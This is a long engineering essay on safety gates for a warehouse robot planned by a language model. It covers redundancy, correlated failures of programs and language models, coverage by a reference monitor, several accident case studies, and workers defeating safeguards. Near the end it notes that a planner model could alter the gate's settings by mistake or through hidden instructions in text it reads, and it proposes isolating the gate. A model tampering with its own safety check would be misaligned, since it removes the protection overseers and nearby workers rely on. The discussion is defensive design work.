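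The committee member also argues that design errors are a bigger concern in complex electronics than random hardware failures, and that modern chips are more reliable than older mechanical parts. Analog Devices sells such chips, so it has an interest in the change, but the calculation supports the basic point. However, a single channel can still have a single point of failure. Category 3 protects against any single hardware fault, including one whose rate an engineer has badly underestimated, while the numerical limit depends on the accuracy of such estimates. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with the company's safety specialists before the standard was published, raises the questions of whether single-channel robots will follow and whether other industries will copy them.

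Part 2 of the standard, which covers complete robot applications, gives a default level for each safety function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists level c for an emergency stop, and level d for a protective stop and for limiting the robot to a reduced speed. A designer can choose another level but must justify it with a more comprehensive risk assessment. A gate that stops the warehouse robot for a person acts as a protective stop, so level d is the natural target. The European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume that it meets the Machinery Directive requirements that the standards cover.

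A chain of safety parts cannot exceed the level of its weakest part. In an example from Ferraro and colleagues, a Class I robot's stop function reaches level b and its gripper's stop function reaches level c. If both have to work for the application to stop safely, the combination reaches level b at most, however good the gripper is.

### How much a second channel adds

Suppose the gate has one channel that fails dangerously once per million hours. The designer adds a second channel, so that either one can stop the robot, and a technician tests both once a year. If failures stay hidden until the test, the gate loses its ability to stop the robot only when both channels fail in the same year.

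A year has 8,760 hours, so each channel has a 0.876% chance of failing during the year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.00876², or about 1 in 13,000. Dividing by 8,760 hours gives a failure rate for the gate of about 9 per billion hours, which is 114 times lower than with one channel. The formula for this rate is λ²T, where λ is the failure rate of one channel and T is the time between tests.

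Real channels share some causes of failure. They may use the same battery, overheat in the same cabinet or receive the same wrong configuration file. Engineers call the shared fraction β and add it to the formula:

rate = ((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ.

With β = 5%, the first term gives 8 per billion hours and the second gives 50. The total is 58, so the second channel improves the gate by a factor of about 17 instead of 114.

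| Design | Dangerous failures per billion hours | In a fleet of 1,000 robots running nonstop, about one every |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 6 weeks |
| Two channels, nothing shared | 9 | 13 years |
| Two channels, 2% shared | 28 | 4 years |
| Two channels, 5% shared | 58 | 2 years |
| Two channels, 5% shared, tested monthly | 51 | 2 years and 3 months |
| Three channels, 5% shared by all three | 50 | 2 years and 3 months |

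Testing twelve times as often or adding a third channel helps little, because neither affects the shared failures. Adding channels can improve the gate by at most a factor of 1 ÷ β, which is 20 here. Reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 2% helps more than either change. A designer can do this by giving each channel its own power supply, running the cables along separate routes and using two different kinds of sensor. ISO 13849's simplified method assumes a shared fraction of 2% if the design scores at least 65 out of 100 points on a checklist of such measures.

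Scientific Technologies notes that, under the categories, several faults with a common cause count as one fault, so two channels that one splash of water can disable do not meet category 3. Even three channels may not be enough. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

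### Separately written programs that fail together

A second computer running a copy of the gate's program protects against a broken processor but not against a wrong rule in the program. Both copies contain the same errors, so if they receive the same input, they fail at the same moment. Two relays from the same factory, by contrast, usually wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study, makes the same distinction between physical wear and design faults.

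One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system compares their outputs. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed for too long. Swedish railways used two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the outputs differed, which is a fail-closed comparison. These designs depend on the programs rarely making the same mistake at the same time.

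Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs by students at two American universities, who each worked alone. Each program used radar data to decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The programs had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran them on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching at one university could not explain the result.

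Some mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that tests remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

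In the published counts, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and two programs picked at random failed together on about 13 per million. The second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of 54. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 1,900. As with the hardware channels, adding a second program to a gate is valuable, but a calculation that assumes independence greatly exaggerates the benefit.

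Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used casual methods, too little testing and too small a problem. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own studies with published failure rates. They also point to the NASA-led study, which used 20 programs and a method close to the one the critics recommended, and found that failures were not independent. The critics had counted identical faults in the code, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

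Two gates that wrongly approve an action always give the same wrong answer, because a gate's verdict is either "yes" or "no". An objection from a former student of Avizienis therefore has less force for gates than for some other systems. The student argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only if its programs make similar errors, since different wrong answers would reveal the problem.

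In Knight and Leveson's experiment, letting three programs vote reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. They did not reject the method, but they warned against relying on it for extremely high reliability by assuming that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require, so tests are unlikely to settle the matter.

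Language models have made separate versions of a program easier to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI coding agents with several companies' models and in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle around three points. Taking the majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but some groups of three still failed 419 times because at least two members shared that mistake.

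### Two gates with the same camera or language model

If two gates use the same camera, a frozen picture defeats both, even if they run different programs. A second camera of the same type protects against a broken cable, but not against glare or darkness, which affect both cameras. A laser scanner supplies its own light and measures distance, so it fails in different conditions.

Two gates that use the same language model share its mistakes about meaning. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical) between the errors of two copies of the same model on forecasting questions. N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation ρ are equivalent to about N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

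If two gates have the same miss rate m and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss an unsafe action is m² + ρm(1 − m). If each missed 10% and their errors were independent, both would miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.68, both would miss 7.1%, so the second gate would catch fewer than a third of the actions that the first one missed. Forecasting is a different task from judging robot commands, so a warehouse would need to measure the correlation for its own gates.

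Buying the second model from another company reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, though some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they will make fewer mistakes, but they may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

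The same problem arises when the planner and the gate are similar models. Kim, Garg and colleagues also had one model mark other models' answers. It tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that such a failure can look just like genuine agreement, so two approvals should not be treated as twice as reliable as one.

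Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that studies of this kind can exaggerate how dependent the models are by simply comparing their agreement with chance. If some questions are hard for everyone, models will fail on the same ones even if neither influences the other. This is a sound point about what causes the agreement, but as Knight and Leveson argued about their programs, shared failures matter in operation whatever their cause. If both gates miss the solvent because flammable liquids are hard to recognise, the robot still puts the crate beside the heater.

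Using different models still helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs, voting gave under 30% of that gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. These results come only from programming tasks. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2026) hopes for more research before anyone calls the approach adequate for safety applications.

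The warehouse robot's language model is therefore best paired with a check that works on a different principle. A scale that weighs the crate, a barcode that identifies the solvent and a fixed list of places where solvents may go can be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the model.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could make MCAS, an automatic protective function, push the aircraft towards the ground. MCAS lowered the nose when the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

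On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. Each time the pilots used the electric trim to raise it, MCAS paused for five seconds and then started again, because the sensor still read too high. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one read about 15. MCAS used the left sensor's reading, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

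The aircraft already had a second sensor, but the original MCAS did not compare the two. Relying on a single input had seemed acceptable because Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and counteract an unwanted activation within seconds. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also activates only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The US aviation regulator cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

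MCAS was a monitor rather than a gate. Its failure resembled a nuisance stop, but an aircraft near the ground has no safe way to stop. Two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the designer has to decide what the machine does when they disagree. MCAS can switch off because pilots can fly without it. If two scanners on the warehouse robot disagree about whether someone is in the aisle, the robot should stop.

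A robot may also have two scanners without any redundancy. Many mobile robots carry one at the front left corner and another at the rear right to cover all sides. Where their fields do not overlap, only one scanner covers each area, so a frozen reading from either leaves part of the surroundings unprotected.

### What redundancy costs

A second channel that can stop the robot also doubles the opportunities to stop it needlessly. Suppose each channel causes one nuisance stop per 10,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots running nonstop would have about 880 such stops a year with one channel and 1,750 with two. ZVEI notes that more unwanted stops also increase the temptation to tamper with the gate. Bypassing the gate can disable both channels.

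A third channel can reduce nuisance stops if the robot stops only when at least two of the three signal a stop, because one false alarm then has no effect. The rate of dangerous failures is slightly higher than with two channels that can each stop the robot alone, because any two failed channels can prevent the working one from stopping the robot. With the earlier figures and 5% shared failures, the rate is about 74 per billion hours, compared with 58 for the two-channel design.

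The voter, the part that counts the channels' votes, can also fail. If it has a single output and that output sticks at "permitted", three healthy channels cannot stop the motors. In a two-channel design, each channel can open its own relay, so a refusal cuts power without passing through a shared part. Three-channel designs need a more complicated arrangement of contacts or more than one voter to do the same.

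Every extra part also needs testing and repair, and adds connections that someone can wire wrongly. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can even make a system less reliable because it adds components. The ISO draft lists simplification among its basic safety principles and advises designers to avoid unnecessary components in the safety system.

A robot with two channels can sometimes keep working after one of them fails. ZVEI proposes "degraded operation", in which the machine continues on the healthy channel for a limited time if an evaluation of the fault shows that this is safe. The warehouse robot could finish carrying its crate to the packing table and then park for repair. If that takes ten minutes and the remaining channel fails on average once per million hours, the chance that it fails during those ten minutes is about one in six million. This estimate holds only if the channels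 fail independently. If water has disabled one channel, the second may be about to fail too, and the robot should stop immediately.

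## Commands that reach the motors without passing the check

A safety gate can refuse only the actions it receives. Suppose the warehouse robot's gate sits between the planner and the motion controller. A technician who drives the robot with a handheld controller sends commands straight to the motion controller, so the gate never receives them. Integration coverage is the share of routes from a command to physical motion that pass through the gate. A gate with excellent rules and reliable hardware can still have low coverage.

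### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a check that cannot be bypassed. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but worried that a legitimate user could write a program to take over the machine. Anderson's panel of experts recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The part of the system that does this must meet three requirements, each of which has an equivalent on a robot.

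| Requirement | On the warehouse robot | How the robot could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Every command that can move a wheel, joint or gripper passes through the gate, whoever or whatever sent it | The handheld controller connects directly to the motion controller |
| Tamper-proof | Nobody can change the gate's rules, settings or wiring without authority, and neither can the planner | The planner runs on the same computer as the gate and can overwrite the file of speed limits |
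| Small enough to analyse and test completely | An engineer can examine every part of the gate that affects its verdict | The gate relies on a language model with billions of parameters |

The third requirement is hard to meet for any gate that interprets meaning. SafeGate's fixed rules are short enough to examine completely, but they rely on a list of hazards from a language model, which is too large to examine that way.

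Designers often want to exempt some programs from the check. Anderson allows this only if the exempt programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. If the warehouse robot has a routine that bypasses the gate to back out of tight corners, engineers have to protect and verify that routine as carefully as they do the gate.

Anderson's example is the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The makers could have counted the whole operating system as part of the check, but it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Testers had also already broken into it several times. A robot designer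 who exempts the motion controller from the check has the same problem, because all of the controller's code then becomes part of the check.

### Routes that a gate on the planner's output can miss

| Route | Example on the warehouse robot | Why the gate misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual and maintenance modes | A technician moves the arm with a handheld controller to free a jammed crate | The commands enter below the planner |
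| Other software | A traffic program tells the robot to make room for another robot | It sends speeds directly to the motion controller |
| Motions built into firmware | At start-up, each joint of the arm turns to find its reference position | The motor drive generates the movement itself |
| Recovery routines | The navigation program reverses and turns when the robot is stuck | The routine starts without a new plan |
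| Newly installed skills | A downloaded program for opening doors includes its own motor commands | Nobody connected it to the gate |
| Gravity and stored energy | The arm sinks when its brake releases, or compressed air moves the gripper | No command is involved |

Designers can easily overlook commands from other software. Many robots use ROS, an open-source framework in which programs exchange messages on named channels. Unless the designer turns on ROS's security features, any program on the robot's network can send messages on the channel that carries speed commands. A test script that a developer forgot to remove could therefore move the robot.

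A designer cannot delete all these routes, because someone has to be able to move the arm when the planner has crashed or a person is trapped. Under Microsoft's safety rules for robots in its own labs, a task that requires people to suspend a safeguard must have its own operating mode, which automatically selects suitable alternative safeguards, or use some other approved protection. The warehouse robot's maintenance mode could limit the arm to 250 mm/s and let it move only while the technician holds down a switch.

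Some recent designs come with a proof of coverage. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin and colleagues describe their governance layer as "provably complete in its mediation of the execution boundary", the point at which an agent's intentions become actions. This is useful for the planner's commands, but the proof doesn't cover commands from a handheld controller that bypasses this boundary.

### Tracing routes back from each actuator

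An engineer who starts at the planner and follows its commands downwards will find the planner's route and little else. To find the other routes, the engineer has to start at each actuator and ask what could make it move, then what could cause that, and so on. For the warehouse robot's left wheel, the search might go like this:

1. The wheel turns if its motor drives it. With the brake off, it also turns if the robot is on a slope or someone pushes it.
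2. The motor turns if the motor drive supplies current. The drive does this when it receives a speed command and also during its built-in self-test.
3. A speed command can come from the motion controller or from a laptop plugged into the drive's service port.
4. The motion controller issues speed commands for the planner, the handheld controller, the recovery routine and the traffic program.

Eight things can therefore move the wheel: the slope, the push, the self-test, the laptop and the four sources in the last step. A gate on the planner's output covers one of them. A gate on motor power covers the six that need motor current, which are all but the slope and the push. If cutting the power also applies the spring brakes, the gate covers those two as well, provided the brakes hold.

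The engineer then repeats the search for the other wheels, every joint and the gripper. Gravity and stored energy matter more for the arm than for the wheels. A 10 kg crate held 1.5 m above the floor can release about 150 joules if a brake fails, and cutting motor power does not prevent this. The remedy is mechanical, such as a second brake, a counterweight or a prop that a technician inserts before working under the arm.

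A gate on motor power covers more commands than a gate on plans, but it receives only a few on/off signals, so it cannot detect that the robot is about to leave solvent beside a heater. The robot therefore still needs a gate on plans.

A designer can also make the gate on plans cover more commands. The gate could attach a code to each command it approves, and the motor drives could reject any command without a valid code. The traffic program and the recovery routine would then have to go through the gate to move the robot. The start-up movements would still bypass it because the drives generate them internally. The program that checks the codes would become part of the gate.

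### What 98% coverage means

Suppose ten of the robot's 10,000 daily actions are unsafe, and the gate approves 1 in 1,000 of the unsafe actions it receives. The number of unsafe actions that go ahead each day is

U × [c × m + (1 − c)],

where U is the number of unsafe actions proposed, c is the coverage and m is the miss rate. The first term counts unsafe actions that the gate wrongly approves, and the second counts those that never reach it.

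| Coverage | Miss rate | Unsafe actions that go ahead per day | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.010 | 100 days |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.020 | 50 days |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.110 | 9 days |
| 98% | 0.1% | 0.210 | 5 days |
| 98% | 0.05% | 0.205 | 5 days |
| 98% | 0 | 0.200 | 5 days |

At 98% coverage, 21 times as many unsafe actions go ahead as at full coverage. Raising coverage to 99% prevents 0.1 unsafe actions a day, while halving the gate's miss rate prevents only 0.005 and eliminating misses would prevent only 0.01. Improving the gate's rules therefore has little effect until the share of unsafe actions that bypass the gate is about as small as the miss rate.

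Published miss rates do not include commands that bypass the safety check. Obi and colleagues tested five gates by submitting all 230 commands to each one, so their results describe gates that check every command.

The formula also assumes that the uncovered routes carry a proportionate share of the unsafe actions. If the robot has 50 routes and the gate covers 49, its coverage is 98%, but the last route may account for far more or far less than 2% of the risk. A start-up movement inside a closed charging bay may never endanger anyone. But if the uncovered route is the maintenance mode and half of all unsafe actions happen there, about five a day go ahead. An engineer should weight each route by how many unsafe commands it is likely to carry and how close people are when it is in use.

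### Coverage lost through updates

Coverage can fall after the robot enters service. If the warehouse robot starts with 49 routes that all pass through the gate, and an update adds a door-opening skill that sends commands to the motors without passing them through the gate, coverage drops from 100% to 98%. The gate has not changed, so tests of the gate alone would give the same results as before.

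An update can also make an existing rule useless. Suppose a rule limits the command "move arm" to a safe speed, and a new version of a skill uses "swing arm" instead. The gate still receives the command but has no rule that applies to it. A fail-closed gate would block any command it does not recognise, causing nuisance stops until someone updated the rules.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that tests each new version of a robot's skill before it takes over. The system checks whether existing programs can still call the skill, whether the safety rules still constrain it, whether its behaviour has got worse, and whether the robot can still recover from its failures. The new version runs first in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then in shadow deployment alongside the old version. After the switch, the system keeps monitoring the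 new version and can go back to the old one.

In a test on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of updates, new versions first replaced old ones without checks, and 60% of activations were unsafe by the last round. With the checks, none were unsafe, although task success was lower (67.4% compared with 72.9%). Sandbox tests alone missed 40% of the problems, and that 40% appeared only in shadow deployment.

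The researchers deliberately included harmful updates, so the 60% figure does not predict what would happen with real robots. Going back to an old version worked in 79.8% of the cases in which a skill's behaviour drifted after activation, and failed in about one in five. A warehouse that relies on undoing bad updates therefore also needs a way to stop the robot when that fails. The warehouse should repeat the backward search from each actuator after every update that adds or changes a source of motor commands.

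### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. Volvo had built it with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that this braking switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving. The computer's commands therefore moved the car without an independent check that would have been active if a person had been driving.

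Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for this arrangement. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could easily misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize their commands if both systems tried to brake. These problems were real, but switching off one system left its task to the other. In draft testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without fully replacing what the Volvo system could do.

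| Time before impact | Speed | What Uber's system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions at each change |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, which it first expected to stay still and then to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her |
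| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | Handed over control as the operator turned the wheel |

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It gave the system time to verify the hazard and work out another path, or the operator time to take over. Uber introduced it because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently. In effect, the system failed open during that second. It had not yet confirmed the danger, so the car carried on for nearly 19 metres.

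After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. It could not, so it planned only a gentle slowdown, although harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber later changed this rule.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash, because Uber's system also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with this limit it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. The system needed to recognise the danger earlier, and by that point it had been detecting her for more than four seconds.

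Volvo simulated how its factory braking system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them, usually by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The real result might have been worse, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and Volvo was testing its own system. Still, the simulation is good evidence that the system could have made a large difference.

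The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to phone records, she was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The system gave her no warning when the suppression began. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars, so nobody else in the car could intervene.

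### The robot cell at Ajin USA

In June 2016, a robot arm crushed Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, at the Ajin USA car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama. She died the next day. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order* uses security-camera footage to reconstruct how she came to be inside the robot's enclosure, or cell, when the robot started.

The cell had a front gate and a rear gate. Ajin's written lockout/tagout procedure told workers to put the robots in manual mode at a control panel and then open the rear gate, which had an interlock that deactivated the robots while it was open. Each person who went in had to hang a personal lock on the gate to keep it open, so that nobody could restart the robots while someone was still inside.

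On the day of the accident, a sensor fault stopped a machine in the cell. An assembly manager and several other employees went in through the front gate without locking out. Another supervisor followed less than a minute later. About half a minute after that, Elsea went in the same way. She was standing a foot and a half from her supervisor when the robot started and struck her.

Workers could clean some sensors from the front of a cell by leaning through a light curtain that protected them from the robot. The sensor Elsea was trying to clear was out of reach from the front and had no light curtain. The rear gate's interlock could have protected everyone in the cell only if somebody had opened that gate.

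A robot that stands still in automatic mode may be waiting for a signal, and a worker who clears a faulty sensor may trigger that signal. Whatever restarted this robot, Ajin admitted in its guilty plea that the machinery could not have started if the workers had followed the lockout procedure.

Elsea's entry was part of a pattern. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, workers entered cells without locking out at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident, in front of supervisors who did not stop them. Managers had known about the problem since at least October 2014, when an internal email warned that employees were bypassing lockout and that some managers condoned it. The plant's safety manager sent further warnings in November 2015 and May 2016, the last one six weeks before Elsea's death.

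A court fined Ajin $500,000, the maximum for the offence, and ordered it to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate. In 2023 a judge upheld most of the citations in a separate case, with penalties of more than $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023).

Better enforcement might have saved Elsea, but the design also made it slower to enter the cell safely than unsafely. In 1984, NIOSH had recommended sensors that detect people anywhere inside the cell. These would not have depended on which gate she used or whether she had a lock with her. Lockout is still necessary with such sensors, because people doing repairs also need protection from stored energy. Ajin's safety manager testified that a robot could fall on someone who had not locked out.

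### How often workers defeat safeguards, and why

Ajin's workers left a safeguard unused, but workers also disable safeguards, which safety engineers call "defeating" them. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) tried to estimate how common this was in German metalworking plants. They used one questionnaire for general estimates and another for specific machines.

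The full German report, available from DGUV, draws on 940 general questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and safety professionals. On average, the respondents estimated that workers had temporarily or permanently defeated just under 37% of protective devices. Safety professionals employed by the plants estimated just under a third. The researchers relied on respondents' opinions because they considered it impractical to inspect every plant.

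The second questionnaire covered 202 cases that inspectors had discovered or employees had pointed out. Obvious tampering may be over-represented, because inspectors can miss changes to software. Most of the machines (58%) were fairly modern, built in 1995 or later. Defeating a device took 12 minutes on average and usually needed no special tool or key.

Time was the most common motive. In the general survey, 43% of the reasons people gave concerned faster work, pressure or higher output. Spending 12 minutes to defeat a guard can seem worthwhile. If the guard delays a worker by 30 seconds at each fault and the machine has ten faults a shift, defeating it saves five minutes a shift, so the worker recovers the 12 minutes within three shifts.

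Operators of the 202 machines also wanted to see what the machine was doing, which a closed guard often prevented. In more than 9% of the cases, they said they could not do the work without defeating the device. Where workers had defeated a device for automatic operation or setting up, about 30 to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the task, so telling the workers on those machines to follow the rules would not have solved the problem.

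In 69% of the cases, workers did not restore the device for automatic operation after the task that had prompted them to defeat it. One reason may be that they saw little danger. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the danger at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety professionals rated it at 4.23. A defeated guard seems safer the longer workers go without an accident, even though the hazard has not changed.

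Companies tolerated the practice in almost 60% of the cases, and in about 14% operators said the company expected it. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown workers how to do it.

### Newer figures

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a 2020–2022 survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals. Respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. In wood and metalworking, the estimated total was 39.6%.

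These results do not show whether the problem has become smaller. The 2006 survey counted protective devices in metalworking, and the newer one counted machines in many industries. A machine with four guards counts as defeated if workers have disabled one of them, so the share of defeated machines can be higher than the share of defeated devices. The newer survey also recruited respondents through trade fairs and social media, so it may have attracted people especially interested in the subject. Among respondents, 57.3% believed that the practice had declined over the previous ten years.

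Respondents most often associated defeating safeguards with troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3%), the kind of work Elsea was doing when she died. Setting up and repairs followed, at just over half each. While 45.4% said workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

In companies where managers tolerated the practice, respondents reported defeated safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Accidents caused by defeated safeguards had happened in 36.8% of the tolerant companies and 17.9% of the others. This is a correlation, and some of the tolerant companies may have had machines that were more awkward to use. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the same survey, gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from defeated safeguards.

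### Reducing the reasons to defeat a safeguard

Under ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, the designer first considers which tasks would tempt someone to defeat the interlock, and then changes the machine so that people can do those tasks safely with the protection in place. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article in a German newsletter on safety standards, also gives priority to reducing the incentive to defeat interlocks, because many machines offer no safe way to set them up or find faults.

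If a motive remains, the designer makes the interlock harder to defeat. The standard's measures include:

- placing the switch out of reach or behind a cover
- fixing its parts so that people cannot easily remove them
- using a coded switch that responds only to its matching part
- having the control system check whether the switch's signals are plausible, for example whether a door that workers use every hour has stayed "closed" all week

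The European standard EN 1088, which ISO 14119 replaced, required that nobody could defeat an interlock by hand or with a readily available object such as a coin or a screw. A determined mechanic will usually get past an interlock that meets only this requirement. Adding obstacles can also slow down legitimate repairs, which gives people more reason to defeat the interlock.

For the warehouse robot, the first step is to find out why people want to get around the gate. If it refuses 100 safe actions a day, workers will look for a way to turn it off, and fixing the rules behind the most frequent refusals will help more than locking the cabinet. The next step is to add a maintenance mode in which the arm moves slowly so that a technician can watch it up close. The robot should leave this mode only when the technician deliberately resets it from outside the arm's reach, and then automatically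 restore every normal check. Under Microsoft's rules, nobody should leave a key that disables safeguards in an unattended robot.

### Securing the gate against intruders

A reference monitor must be tamper-proof, so a gate that people can reconfigure over a network needs protection from intruders. In 2017, intruders gained access to a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers, which shut down a process when conditions become dangerous. During the intrusion, some of the controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, which led to the discovery of the intrusion. Failing closed helped here, but it does not protect against a harmful change that causes no fault.

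Anderson listed several things that the reference monitor does not provide and engineers have to add: reliable identification of users, physical protection of the equipment, secure communications, and hardware that works properly or tolerates faults. The warehouse robot's gate needs all four. It should accept new settings only from an identified person authorized to change them, and only if it can verify that nobody altered the settings in transit. A locked cabinet protects the wiring, and regularly comparing the settings with an approved copy can reveal a change that got past these protections.

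Networks can also spread one intrusion to many robots. Anderson warned that networked computers often accept each other's messages on the questionable assumption that the sender is secure. If one server distributes speed limits to a fleet of 50 robots, anyone who controls it can weaken all 50 gates at once. Requiring a person to turn a switch on each robot before it accepts new limits would prevent this, but urgent corrections would take much longer to reach the fleet. A compromise is to let the server tighten limits remotely but require the switch for any change that loosens them. However, some changes that look stricter, such as forbidding all movement near a fire exit, can trap a robot in a dangerous place.

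The planner needs the same restrictions as any other user. A language model that can run programs on the robot's computer might change the gate's settings by mistake, or because someone has hidden instructions in text it reads. Anderson's panel designed the reference monitor to restrict users like this, who have legitimate access to the machine and can run programs on it. Putting the gate on a separate computer that accepts proposed actions from the planner, but no changes to its settings, prevents the planner from changing them.

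## What tests and proofs can show about a safety check

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot reports that its safety gate has never approved an unsafe action. This record means little unless the gate has received many unsafe actions. A proof does not depend on such counts, because it can cover every possible input to the gate, but it applies only to the parts of the robot it describes.

### The rule of three

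If the gate approves each unsafe command with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it handles n of them without a miss is (1 − p)^n. A high miss rate makes a clean record unlikely. The upper 95% limit is the miss rate at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it works well for about 30 or more trials.

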